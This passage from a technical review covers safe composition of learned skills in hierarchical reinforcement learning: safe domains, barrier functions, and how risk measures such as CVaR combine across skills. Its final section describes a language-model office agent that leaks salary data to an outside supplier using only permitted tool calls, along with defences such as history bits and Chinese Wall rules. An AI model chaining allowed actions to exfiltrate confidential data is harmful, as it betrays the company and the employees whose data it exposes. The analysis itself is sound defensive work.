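The designer starts with the controller that completes the task, then adds controllers that prepare it, then controllers that prepare those. During a run, a program goes through the list in the same order and activates the first controller whose domain contains the ball's current state. If someone knocks the ball sideways, the program activates whichever controller now applies, because it follows no fixed plan.

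Burridge and colleagues ensure safety by shrinking each controller's domain to a region that avoids the obstacles and that the ball never leaves under that controller. This also removes states that would lead to a collision several bounces later. A controller takes over only when the ball is inside its safe domain and then keeps it there, so at least that controller is still available at the next decision.

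The order of the list matters for reaching the goal, but the safety argument does not depend on it. The argument therefore extends to a manager that learns from reward. Such a manager could choose any skill whose safe domain contains the current state, and every run would stay safe, provided the manager could not override the start sets.

Burridge and colleagues ran three experiments of 60 throws each.

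| Experiment | Ball brought to rest at the goal |
|---|---|
| Formally safe domains, careful throws | 49 (82%) |
| Unproven back-up controllers added, careful throws | 57 (95%) |
| Back-up controllers, wild throws | 23 (38%) |

In the first experiment, the robot knocked the ball outside every safe domain five times on the way over the beam and six times while switching from catching to palming, where the ball rests on the paddle. These were formal safety failures as well as task failures, because according to the theory the ball should have stayed inside the domains. The catching controller was included only to reduce the ball's energy between juggling and palming, since juggling left it with too much energy to be palmed directly. Burridge and colleagues had no calculated domain for catching, so they used a rough estimate.

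In the second experiment, the catching domain was smaller, and controllers that worked in practice but had no proof surrounded the proven domains. The robot recovered from 52 failed catches and lost the ball in only three. In the third experiment, many throws landed too far away for the arm to reach in time. The robot succeeded on 23 of the 25 good throws that landed near the paddle. The domains described only the ball, on the assumption that the arm would be in the right place.

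### Training skills to meet each other

Burridge and colleagues matched their controllers by hand. In skill chaining, a robot learns to match its skills by building them backwards from the goal, so that each new skill ends where the following one can start. Other methods train the skills separately and then retrain each one to start from the states in which the previous skill ends. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* that a skill that can start from a wider range of states often ends in a wider range too, so the next skill has to handle even more starting states, and the problem gets worse along the chain.

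Their method, T-STAR, also trains each skill to end in a good place. A neural network called a discriminator learns to give a score near 1 to states from which the next skill has succeeded, and near 0 to states in which the current skill tends to end. The current skill's reward is then

$$R_i = \lambda_1 R_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_3\, D_{i+1}(s_{\text{end}})$$

The second term rewards the skill for imitating a set of demonstrations. The third term is the discriminator's score for the final state, and it applies only when the skill completes its own subtask.

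Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR on a simulated robot arm that assembled a table and a chair in four steps each. T-STAR fully assembled 87% of the tables and 56% of the chairs, compared with 59% and 0% for a method that only widened the starting states. On the chair, the other method learned the first three steps but never the last, because the third skill left the parts in too many different positions. T-STAR kept those end states close together.

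These figures measure task failure. Lee and colleagues did not report how often the arm hit something or threw a part across the workspace, so we can't tell whether better hand-offs also made the robot safer. The arm also returned to its home position after each step, which makes joining skills much easier than it is for a robot that switches skills while moving at 2 metres per second. To use the method for safety, a team could train the discriminator on starting states that led to harmless runs. Even then, a large enough task reward could outweigh the bonus for ending safely.

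The skills also fit only one order. If a manager may use any order, every skill must end in a state from which any other skill can start. Three skills make six ordered pairs to match, and ten make ninety. A common safe set avoids this growth because each skill only has to match that set.

### Skills with control barrier functions

A control barrier function enforces a safe set one action at a time. It is a function $b(s)$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In its simplest form, the rule for the controller is

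$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, b(s)$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Well inside the set, $b$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the warehouse robot, let $b = d - v^2/2a$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. If the robot brakes at a rate $u$, then $b$ changes at the rate $v(u/a - 1)$, and the rule becomes

$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\kappa b}{v}\right)$$

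The table gives the braking this requires at 2 metres per second, with $\kappa = 1$ per second and a maximum braking rate of 1 metre per second squared.

| Distance to shelf | Spare distance $b$ | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m | None |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.75 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m | 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | −1 m | 1.5 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver |

A skill that obeys the rule from 4 metres out never reaches the last row, and a skill that takes over there has no permitted action.

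*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated vehicles five skills of this kind: cruising, speeding up, yielding and changing lane to the left or right. At each moment, a skill picks the action that minimises a learned cost, subject to a barrier constraint for each nearby vehicle and for the edges of the road. Training adjusts the cost and how early the vehicle reacts, but it cannot remove the constraints.

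Their theorem states that if the constraints hold at the start and every action satisfies the barrier rule, the constraints hold from then on. It assumes two conditions that the designer must ensure. The constraint for another vehicle must already hold when that vehicle comes into sensor range, and at every later moment there must be a permitted action within the limits of the brakes and steering.

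There may also be a gap at the hand-off between skills. The learned settings include the size and shape of the safety zone around a vehicle, so the zone can differ between skills. If yielding uses a smaller zone than cruising, a vehicle could already be violating cruising's constraint when it switches from yielding to cruising. Giving all the skills the same minimum zone would remove this problem, but each skill would still need a permitted action at every hand-off.

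Ahmad and colleagues tested the system in five traffic layouts. The table gives the share of vehicles that reached their destination under the trained manager, a manager that picked skills at random, and the best of four methods without barrier functions.

| Layout | Trained manager | Random manager | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 94% | 48% |
| Intersection | 97% | 86% | 73% |
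| Roundabout | 99% | 68% | 85% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 65% | 75% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 91% | 11% |

The random manager is the most relevant test, because if the skills are safe under every manager, a random one should waste time but cause no crashes. About a third of its vehicles failed at the roundabout and the bottleneck. But the success rate counts crashing, driving off the road and getting stuck until time runs out all as failures, so those failures could all be harmless delays, or many of them could be collisions.

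The trained manager's results do not settle the question either, because its reward penalized collisions. Still, the skills clearly mattered. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced them with skills that had no barrier constraints, no vehicle succeeded in four of the layouts, and only 14% did at the intersection.

They also ran the kind of reuse test missing from the work on safe option-critic. They trained skills at the intersection and trained new managers to use them in the merging and roundabout layouts. In both, 96% of vehicles reached their destination, compared with 99% when the skills were trained in the same layout. This is encouraging for a team that wants to move skills between warehouses, although the new managers presumably had the same collision penalty.

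### Safe agents that do not finish

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* reports safety and success separately. Its manager gives each agent a subgoal at fixed intervals, and a fixed controller adjusts every movement towards the subgoal so that the agent keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours:

$$\text{distance} \ge r_{\text{safe}} + d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

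Here $v$ is the closing speed and $d_0$ is a small extra margin. The last term is the braking distance, so an agent that satisfies this constraint still has room to stop when the manager changes its subgoal.

In the runs without a learned manager, each agent headed straight for its final goal. An agent counts as successful only if it stays safe and reaches its goal, so subtracting the success rate from the safety rate gives the share of agents that stayed safe but didn't reach their goals. The other failures are agents that didn't stay safe.

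| Environment | Unsafe, no manager | Unsafe, with manager | Safe but unfinished, no manager | Safe but unfinished, with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 2.4% | 0.2% | 48.4% | 12.5% |
| Target | 1.2% | 0.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Line | 3.1% | 0.3% | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| Bicycle | 2.8% | 1.4% | 42.5% | 33.9% |
| Linear drone | 0.4% | 0.2% | 56.7% | 6.1% |
| Crazyflie drone | 1.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

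Nearly all the failures were unfinished tasks, which is how a safe worker should fail. A study that reported only the success rate would make the controller look much more dangerous than it was.

However, the share of unsafe agents also fell in every environment when the learned manager set the subgoals. According to the safety theorem, the choice of subgoal should make no difference. The researchers attribute the remaining violations to limits that the proof leaves out, namely that the controller acts at separate moments, considers only the nearest neighbours and sees only part of the scene. A good manager probably keeps agents out of the crowded spots where these limits matter. By the same reasoning, a manager with an incentive to send agents into crowds could make violations more common, but the experiments did not include such a manager.

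The proof also requires that a feasible action exist at every moment. An agent that moves in two dimensions has two controls, and the proof allows at most two constraints to be at their limit at once, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent with neighbours pressing in on three sides.

### What a common safe set costs

Finding a safe set can take a lot of work. Burridge and colleagues had no formula for the region in which juggling was safe. They guessed an ellipsoid, simulated one bounce from it, and adjusted the shape by hand until every state landed back inside. Near the beam the simulation was too inaccurate, so they built the region from recorded bounces. Their search covered four numbers, which described the ball's horizontal position and velocity. The observations in Lee and colleagues' furniture task contain 72 numbers, too many to search by hand.

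The resulting set may also be small. Burridge and colleagues called theirs "extremely conservative", and the success of the unproven back-up controllers suggests that larger safe regions existed. In the first experiment, successful runs took 17.6 seconds on average, and the robot spent 9.8 of those seconds waiting for the ball to enter the small region from which it could cross the beam.

The warehouse team faces a similar choice. The easiest common safe set caps every skill at 1 metre per second so that *turn* can always take over, but the robot then needs 40 seconds instead of 20 to travel a 40-metre aisle. The stopping-distance set allows higher speeds, but *turn* must then handle a robot that arrives at 2 metres per second with plenty of room, most likely by slowing it down before turning.

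Every version also relies on a model of how the machine moves. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking rate, the robot needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. Every skill built around the old braking rate then has the same error, so switching skills offers no protection. The team can plan for the worst likely floor, but that lowers the permitted speed at any given distance by 29%. The model does not have to be perfect. Ahmad and colleagues got good results with a simplified vehicle model in a more detailed physics simulator, although their guarantee covers only the simplified vehicle.

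Some skills do not fit the usual constraints. The constraint-manifold researchers say their system is less suitable for tasks with complicated physical contact, such as handling objects. *Fetch* has to touch the bin it lifts, so a rule that keeps the robot a minimum distance from everything would stop *fetch* from working. The team would need a different constraint for the moment of contact, and *cruise* would have to be safe with whatever position and load *fetch* leaves it.

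Finally, keeping skills inside a set of positions and speeds does not limit their total cost. In Lin and Brown's counterexample, both skills could stay inside such a set while the total cost reached twice the limit. A designer can fix this by adding the cost so far to the state and keeping in $K$ only those states from which every skill can stay within the limit. Each skill then has to take the running total into account and act more cautiously as the allowance runs out, even if an earlier skill used most of it.

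## Does a risk penalty on each skill limit the risk of the whole run?

A common safe set rules out harm, but designers can't always find one, so many settle for skills that are unlikely to do harm. Safe option-critic does this with a risk penalty on each option but not on the manager. Whether low-risk skills make a low-risk run depends on how the designer measures risk, because the chance of harm, variance and CVaR combine differently across skills.

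### Small chances of harm accumulate

Suppose a run may have at most a 5% chance of harm, and each skill has a 4% chance. One skill passes, but two independent skills fail, and ten fail badly:

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%, \qquad 1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 33.5\%$$

If 4% is an upper limit from every start state, these figures are the worst possible, even if the skills are not independent, because the second skill has at least a 96% chance of finishing safely no matter how the first one ended. An average over test runs doesn't guarantee this. If *turn* causes harm on 1% of slow starts and 31% of fast ones, and a tenth of the tests used fast starts, the average is 4%, but a manager that always starts *turn* fast faces a 31% risk.

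A designer can also start with a risk limit for the whole run and divide it among the manager's choices. The chance that at least one skill does harm never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, so ten skills at 0.5% each stay within a 5% limit in any order. With thirty choices, the allowance falls to 0.17% each. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) warns that option-critic training can produce options that stop at nearly every step. On an errand of 6,000 motor commands, the manager would then make nearly 6,000 choices, and each could carry a risk of only about one in 120,000.

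The option-safety estimate of Ascari and colleagues covers each skill only up to the hand-off, so it leaves out the risk that accumulates across skills. An estimate for the whole run would have to include the manager's later choices, and the team would have to learn it again for each new manager.

The reweighting of the manager's choices also has little effect on moderate risks. If a manager would otherwise pick a 96% safe option and a fully safe one equally often, it still picks the riskier one 49% of the time after reweighting. Over ten such choices, the chance of harm is about 18%.

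*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) searches for the skills with the lowest predicted risk in the current state. Choosing these skills can still make the whole run riskier if they achieve less, because the run then needs more of them. Ten skills at 1% risk each carry a total risk of 9.6%, compared with 7.8% for two skills at 4% each.

### Variance depends on how the manager combines outcomes

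For two rewards $X$ and $Y$, the variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

If each has variance 1, the total has variance 0 when they always offset each other, 2 when they are uncorrelated and 4 when they always move together.

The manager can determine which of these happens. Say the first skill earns +1 or −1 with equal probability. The manager then chooses between a skill that always earns +1 and one that always earns −1.

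| Manager's second choice | Possible totals | Variance of total |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the first result | 0 | 0 |
| Always +1 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| A coin flip | −2, 0, 2 | 2 |
| The same as the first result | −2, 2 | 4 |

In every row, the first skill has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0, whichever second skill the manager chooses, so a variance penalty on each skill is the same in every row. A manager trained on reward would choose +1 here, but the other three rows also have the same average return, zero.

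The gap widens with the number of skills. Ten rewards of variance 1 have a total variance of 10 if they are uncorrelated and 100 if they always move together. By contrast, the standard deviation of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate standard deviations. A designer could use this to set limits, but would have to measure each stage's standard deviation across complete runs under the actual manager. In the last row of the table, for example, the second stage has a standard deviation of 1 across runs, although each skill the manager can choose there has a standard deviation of zero.

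### CVaR adds up only for fixed losses

Consider again two independent skills, each with a 4% chance of losing 1 unit. The worst 5% of outcomes for one skill include all of its losses, so its CVaR is $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$. When both run, they lose 2 units in 0.16% of runs and 1 unit in another 7.68%. The worst 5% of runs therefore have an average loss of

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 2 + 0.0484 \times 1}{0.05} \approx 1.03$$

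This is below 1.6, the sum of the two CVaRs. The sum is always an upper limit when the losses are fixed random quantities. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same inequality for rewards, reversed because low rewards are the bad outcomes.

However, a manager can change a skill's losses by changing where the skill starts. If a fast start raises the second skill's possible loss from 1 unit to 3, the CVaR of the run rises to 2.63. Testing *turn* only from slow starts would miss this increase.

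Testing every start state is still not enough. Suppose *cruise* loses nothing and leaves the robot at either end of an aisle with equal probability. At one end, the manager calls a skill that always loses 0.8. At the other, it calls a skill with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 40. Each skill has a CVaR of 0.8 at the worst 5%, so both meet a limit of 0.8. But the worst 5% of complete runs include every loss of 40, and the rest of that 5% consists of losses of 0.8:

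$$\frac{0.0005 \times 40 + 0.0495 \times 0.8}{0.05} \approx 1.19$$

The run exceeds the limit by 49%, although every skill meets the limit from every state where that skill starts. This happens because the tests compared each skill's bad outcomes only with other outcomes from the same starting point, while the run's CVaR compares them with everything that can happen in the run.

A cruder limit holds for any manager. If losses are never negative, the average over the worst 5% cannot exceed 20 times the overall average. Average losses add across skills, so a designer can limit the average loss of each skill and multiply the total by 20. In the aisle example, the average loss is 0.42, which gives a limit of 8.4, about seven times the true CVaR.

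### A safer choice at the start can look riskier later

Limits on each skill's CVaR also fail to control the CVaR of the run for a more basic reason. Suppose *cruise* knocks over a rack in 5% of shifts, losing 10 each time, and loses nothing in the others. After an accident, the manager can call a slow clean-up, which always loses another 2, or a quick one, which has a 10% chance of losing another 10.

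| When the designer measures CVaR | Slow clean-up | Quick clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift, counting all losses | 12 | 11 |
| After the accident, counting further losses | 2 | 10 |

At the start of the shift, the worst 5% of outcomes are exactly the shifts with an accident. The choice of clean-up therefore affects the shift's CVaR only through the average loss after the accident, which is 2 for the slow clean-up and 1 for the quick one. But if CVaR is measured after the accident, the worst 5% of outcomes for the quick clean-up are all failures. A designer who trains each skill for a low CVaR would therefore prefer the slow clean-up, which raises the CVaR of the shift.

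Measures with this property are time-inconsistent. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) describes consistency as the requirement that a plan optimal at the start remains optimal at every later stage. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues studied how coherent risk measures, which include CVaR, relate to step-by-step optimisation (2007, cited in *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*, 2017).

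The exact relation between earlier and later CVaRs is a theorem that Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, credit to Pflug and Pichler and to Chow and co-authors. For losses, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\,\xi(s')}(Z \mid s')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of outcomes counted as worst, and the weights $\xi(s')$ lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1. They give more weight to the worse branches and also change the fraction used in each branch from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\xi(s')$. In the warehouse, $\xi$ is 20 after an accident, so a skill that runs then should use the fraction $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, which covers all outcomes, instead of always using 5%.

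A manager could therefore include the current fraction in the state and pass it to each skill. Researchers built planning algorithms on this idea for several years. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) then showed that such algorithms can choose the wrong policy for CVaR, however finely they divide the range of fractions. A similar decomposition does work for value at risk, the threshold that losses exceed with a stated probability.

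Godbout and Durand traced the fault to how these algorithms evaluate a policy. The algorithms can assign a policy a better CVaR than it really has, which makes it look safer than it is. Godbout and Durand also found a decision problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting fraction, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk a designer cares about.

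Tracking the total so far is more dependable. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does this by including a running total, called "stock", in the state. In a small grid, its agent switched from a risky goal with a higher average return to a safe one as the researchers made it more risk-averse.

Another approach is to change the risk measure. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) contrasts the CVaR of the whole return with a dynamic version that assumes the worst fraction of transitions at every step. The dynamic version is time-consistent, and its optimal policy needs only the current state. But applying it at each hand-off in the aisle example underestimates the risk, giving 0.8 when the run's true CVaR is 1.19. Over many hand-offs it can instead be far too cautious, because ten independent outcomes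 that each fall in the worst 5% would occur together only about once in 10 trillion runs.

### Penalising the variance of the whole return

Researchers working on option-critic moved from the risk of single options to the risk of the whole run several years ago. Jain and Precup replaced the penalty on one TD error with a penalty on the variance of the entire return, which they estimate with a Bellman equation:

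$$\sigma(z,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2 + \gamma^2\,\sigma(z',a')\big]$$

Here $z$ is the current state together with the running option, and $\sigma(z,a)$ is the variance of the return after action $a$. The equation holds because the gap between the actual return and its forecast is this step's TD error plus $\gamma$ times the gap at the next step. When the forecasts are right on average, these two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The variance of the return is then the expected sum of all future squared TD errors, with later errors weighted less.

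This lets the penalty account for distant hazards. In the paper's four-room grid, a frozen cell gives a random reward with standard deviation 8. If that reward arrives after ten further steps, it adds $0.99^{20} \times 64 \approx 52$ to the variance. With the paper's penalty weight $\psi$ of 0.1, the cell lowers the objective by about 5 points, roughly as much as a ten-step detour would. With exact values, a penalty on only the first TD error would give this cell no weight.

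The new penalty also applies to all three parts of the hierarchy. An option's internal policy learns from $Q - \psi\sigma$ for each action, and the manager learns from the same quantity for each option. The stopping rule compares an option's value and variance with the average of the manager's choices, so an option with unusually high variance becomes more likely to stop. At a junction, for example, fast driving might have an expected return of 10 and a variance of 25, while slow driving has an expected return of 8 and a variance of 1. With $\psi = 0.1$, the scores are 7.5 and 7.9, so the manager learns to drive slowly, whereas in safe option-critic it would learn to drive fast.

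As in safe option-critic, the algorithm doesn't exactly match the theory, because the proof averages over possible next states while the algorithm uses the state the agent actually reached. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) defines the error with the next state and action that actually occurred, which makes the equation exact, but its agent has no options.

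When an option may stop, Jain and Precup's algorithm also updates the value using the highest value among the next options, and the variance using the lowest variance among them. At the junction, this combines the fast option's return of 10 with the slow option's variance of 1, although no option offers both. The algorithm can therefore underestimate risk at the point where one option ends and another begins.

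Jain and Precup trained four options in 50 trials. The penalty greatly reduced the standard deviation of returns across trials, and in sample runs the agent went around the ice. They also measured variance directly by running 25 trained policies 100 times from each starting cell, and it was lower with the penalty. In two simulated robot tasks, scores varied less between training runs, which shows that training became more consistent but not that a single trained robot's outcomes vary less.

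*Safe Policy Learning with Constrained Return Variance* (Jain, 2019) derives the same three gradients and reports 100 runs on the grid, again with four options. The agent with the penalty visited the frozen hallway less often. The paper's robot tests use an agent without options, so they provide no evidence about managers. Jain used one penalty weight throughout and suggested that future work give each option its own. Neither paper tests a new manager that has to use options trained earlier.

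*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses less computation to estimate the variance by removing the separate network that learns it. In a simulated superconductor factory, its best-performing version reduced the variability of product quality by 74% and the standard deviation of returns by 63%. But the estimate measures how much the learned values have fluctuated, which is only a proxy for the variance of the return. The convergence proof requires the penalty to be bounded but does not require it to be accurate. The agent also has only one level.

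### Options trained for the worst tenth of runs

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, applied CVaR to a whole hierarchy. They wanted options that still work when a simulator has the wrong friction, mass or joint damping. Their method, OC3, draws these parameters from a distribution and minimises the average loss of a run, subject to a limit on the average loss in the worst 10%:

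$$\min\ \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad v + \frac{1}{0.1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C - v)\big] \le \zeta$$

The total loss is $C$, and the limit is $\zeta$. Training adjusts $v$ until it marks the boundary of the worst 10%, at which point the left-hand side equals the CVaR. An adjustable weight $\lambda$ turns the limit into a penalty. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, each unit of loss beyond $v$ counts as six units.

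OC3 handles the time inconsistency of CVaR by adding a running account to the state. The account $x$ starts at $v$, and every cost $c$ reduces it:

$$x' = \frac{x - c}{\gamma}$$

If $x$ is negative at the end of the run, the agent receives the penalty. The manager, the internal policies and the stopping rules all take $x$ as input, and the penalty changes the gradients of all three. The manager can therefore choose a more careful skill after heavy early losses, which it could not do if its input were only the robot's position and speed.

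Hiraoka and colleagues tested OC3 on three simulated robots, each with two kinds of parameter distribution, and trained it 36 times in each of the six settings. They set the limit $\zeta$ to the best CVaR that any of three comparison methods achieved. OC3 met this limit in at least 35 of the 36 runs in every setting. In the worst 10% of cases, it did better than options trained only for the average. It also did better on average than options trained only for bad conditions.

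The learned behaviour also shows why the manager's choice of option matters. A simulated two-legged cheetah learned one option for running and another for steadying its body, and used the second mainly under rare conditions. A one-legged hopper usually jumped onto a box and slid across it, but stopped in front of the box when the floor was very slippery. The researchers did not remove the penalty from one level at a time, so it is unclear how much the manager contributed. They also defined loss as negative task reward and did not count falls or collisions separately.

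The proofs behind OC3 assume that the uncertain parameters vary independently from state to state. A real floor that is slippery usually stays slippery for the whole run, so different skills tend to incur losses in the same runs. Suppose 10% of floors are slippery and each of ten skills loses 1 unit on a slippery floor. The worst 10% of runs lose 10 units on average if the floor stays the same throughout the run, but about 2.8 if each skill gets a new random floor. In the experiments, Hiraoka and colleagues set the parameters randomly when they initialised the environment, which is closer to keeping the same floor throughout.

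### A risk penalty on the manager alone

Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *MARS-DA*, reverse the arrangement in safe option-critic by leaving the skills alone and penalising the manager. Their agent sells power from a simulated 100-megawatt generator. A "safe" worker prefers to sell a day ahead at a fixed price, and a "speculator" prefers the volatile real-time market. Chen and colleagues freeze both workers and train a manager that mixes their proposals each hour. For an hourly profit $p$, the manager's reward is

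$$r = \frac{p}{1000} - \frac{5}{2}\left(\frac{p}{100}\right)^2$$

The penalty is calculated separately for each hour and grows with the square of that hour's profit. It is therefore the same whether good and bad hours offset each other or cluster, although the variance of the total profit differs greatly between the two cases. It also penalizes large gains as much as large losses. If $p$ is in dollars, the reward is highest at a profit of $2 an hour, while the reported profits for 2022 work out to nearly $7,000 an hour.

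Even so, the results were good. The main measure, the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation), was 0.98 in 2022, compared with 0.70 for the best comparison method, a single-level agent trained on CVaR. In the 2024–25 test, accumulated profit never fell more than 8% from a peak, while every comparison method had a fall of at least 55%.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the manager with a fixed half-and-half mixture of the same frozen workers. The mixture earned more money, but its Sharpe ratio was only 0.46. This is clear evidence that the risk of a run depends on how a manager combines its skills, even if the skills never change. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because that would require another learned manager trained on profit alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the manager giving the speculator less weight when prices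 are volatile, but the correlation between that weight and volatility was only −0.075.

### Dividing an allowance among skills

A team that wants to reuse skills needs to know whether it can divide the total risk allowance among them, and what a new manager must track.

| Measure | Can each skill have its own share? | What the manager must track |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Yes, if each share holds from every start state | Allowance left |
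| Chance of harm | Yes, on the same condition | Allowance left |
| Variance | Only with information about how results move together | Reward so far |
| CVaR | Not from separate tests of each skill | Loss so far |

The expected costs of the skills add up exactly to the expected cost of the run, and when the cost is money, a manager can divide the budget during the run. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025), the upper level sets the fraction of the budget to spend, and the lower level chooses repairs that fit within that amount, so the system never overspends.

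The warehouse team could treat the chance of harm in a similar way. If *cruise* has a risk of at most 0.1% from every start state, *turn* 0.3% and *fetch* 1%, then a manager with a 5% allowance can make eight calls to *cruise*, four to *turn* and three to *fetch*, in any order. With each call, the manager subtracts the skill's risk from the allowance, and it cannot call a skill whose risk exceeds what remains. Once the allowance runs out, the robot needs a way to stop that carries no further risk.

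Variance and CVaR can't be accounted for this way, because the same skill can add a lot of risk to one run and offset risk in another. In the example with rewards of +1 and −1, the manager can offset the first result only if it knows what that result was. Jain and Precup's manager sees only the current state, so it can do this only when that state reveals the earlier reward. OC3 gives its manager the missing information, but the manager and skills learn together under one limit for the whole run. A team that freezes those skills and trains a new manager would have to both keep the running account of rewards in the state and train the new manager on the run's CVaR.

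## Can steps that are each permitted add up to harm?

OC3 can keep a running total of losses because each loss happens at a particular step and has a size. Some harms have no such step. For example, a company might let its office agent, a language model that works by calling tools, read the salary file so that it can prepare the payroll, and email outside suppliers so that it can order stationery. If the agent reads the file and then emails the contents to a supplier, it leaks everyone's salary using only actions the company allows.

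### Why no step rule fits

A step rule judges each action separately, so it has only four possible settings for these two actions.

| Step rule | Payroll | Stationery orders | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow both actions | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Block reading the file | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| Block outside email | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Block both | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

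Only the first setting lets the agent do both jobs, and it also allows the leak.

A stricter check could search the text of each email, since the tool call's arguments include that text. It would catch a pasted copy of the file but might miss a summary. The number 52,000 also looks the same whether it is a salary or the price of a delivery van, and nothing in the email records where it came from.

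In physical tasks, a rule can often catch a harmful combination of steps because the effects of earlier actions remain in the state. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a household agent puts a phone in a microwave and turns it on. Both actions are ordinary, but the phone is already inside before the agent turns on the microwave, so a rule with access to the complete state can forbid the second action. Reading a file, by contrast, changes nothing in the mail system, so a rule that checks only the mail system and the email cannot detect that the agent has read the file.

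### Putting the past into the state

The missing information fits in one bit, $h$, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the agent reads the salary file:

$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \text{read the salary file} \\ h_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Once the state includes $h$, the company can forbid this state-action pair:

$$\big((s,\ h = 1),\ \text{email an outsider}\big)$$

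The leak is now an ordinary hard constraint, so if every skill obeys it, Lin and Brown's argument covers any sequence of those skills.

This rule also blocks harmless actions, such as ordering stationery after preparing the payroll, so a sensible manager would place the orders first. Alternatively, the designer can label the salary file and everything the agent derives from it, and block only emails that carry the label. This works well for conventional software, where the code determines which inputs can affect which outputs. But a language model can draw on anything in its context, the text it is currently working from. Once the file is there, a cautious designer has to label everything the model writes until it starts again with a fresh context.

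However, a worker that sees only its own subtask will struggle to obey a constraint that depends on $h$. Suppose an orchestrator, a model that acts as the manager, gives the payroll to one subagent and the emails to another. The second subagent receives a list of figures and an instruction to send it to a supplier. If the list and the instruction look the same whether the figures are salaries or prices, the subagent's policy has to treat both cases alike:

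$$\pi(\text{send} \mid \text{figures},\ h=0) = \pi(\text{send} \mid \text{figures},\ h=1)$$

It can respect the constraint only by never sending figures to outsiders, which would prevent it from doing its job.

In the options framework, the start set of the emailing skill should exclude states where $h$ is 1. Whatever enforces this needs access to $h$. It could be the orchestrator, or a gateway the company installs to log every tool call made during the task. The gateway is safer if training rewards the orchestrator only for finishing, because the orchestrator then gains nothing by passing on a fact that would stop the job.

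### Permission that depends on past access

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gave mathematical form to a rule of this kind that financial firms already used. An analyst who has seen an oil company's confidential plans must not advise a competing oil company. The model therefore groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes and lets each analyst open the files of at most one company in each class. An analyst may start with either Oil Company A or Oil Company B, but can't then open the other's files. The analyst may still open Bank A's files, because the bank is in a different class.

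The system has to record which companies' files each analyst has opened, but this record can be small. Suppose there are three classes of three companies each. In each class, an analyst who follows the policy has opened either no files or one company's files, which gives four options per class and $4^3 = 64$ possible records per analyst, however long the analyst has worked there.

Brewer and Nash compared their policy with the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard design for military systems that assigns fixed security labels to people and files. Management could use these labels to assign each analyst one company per class in advance, but the analysts would lose their freedom to choose. Clearing every analyst for every company would restore that freedom but remove the protection. If an analyst fell ill, management also could not tell from the labels whether a colleague was barred from taking over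 because they had already opened a competitor's files.

Restricting what each person reads is still not enough. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another may read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, the second can read them there, even though both have followed the reading rule. Brewer and Nash therefore also bar anyone who can read one company's confidential information from writing to another company's files. This is a considerable restriction, because an analyst who can read two clients' confidential files can write to neither. Subagents that share a notes file could pass on information in the same way.

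Brewer and Nash also insist that the record belong to the person, not to each program the person runs. Otherwise, an analyst could open both oil companies' files by using two programs. A company that uses subagents needs the same precaution. If $h$ returns to 0 whenever the orchestrator starts a new subagent, even one that receives text from the salary file, the rule doesn't protect that text.

### Connections that undo secrecy

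The analysts' leak required someone to copy a file, but connecting secure components can be enough to cause a leak. McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that connecting systems can destroy noninterference, the requirement that what the public sees should not depend on what confidential users do.

A small device illustrates how this can happen. It takes two confidential bits, $H_1$ and $H_2$, generates a random bit $R$, and publishes

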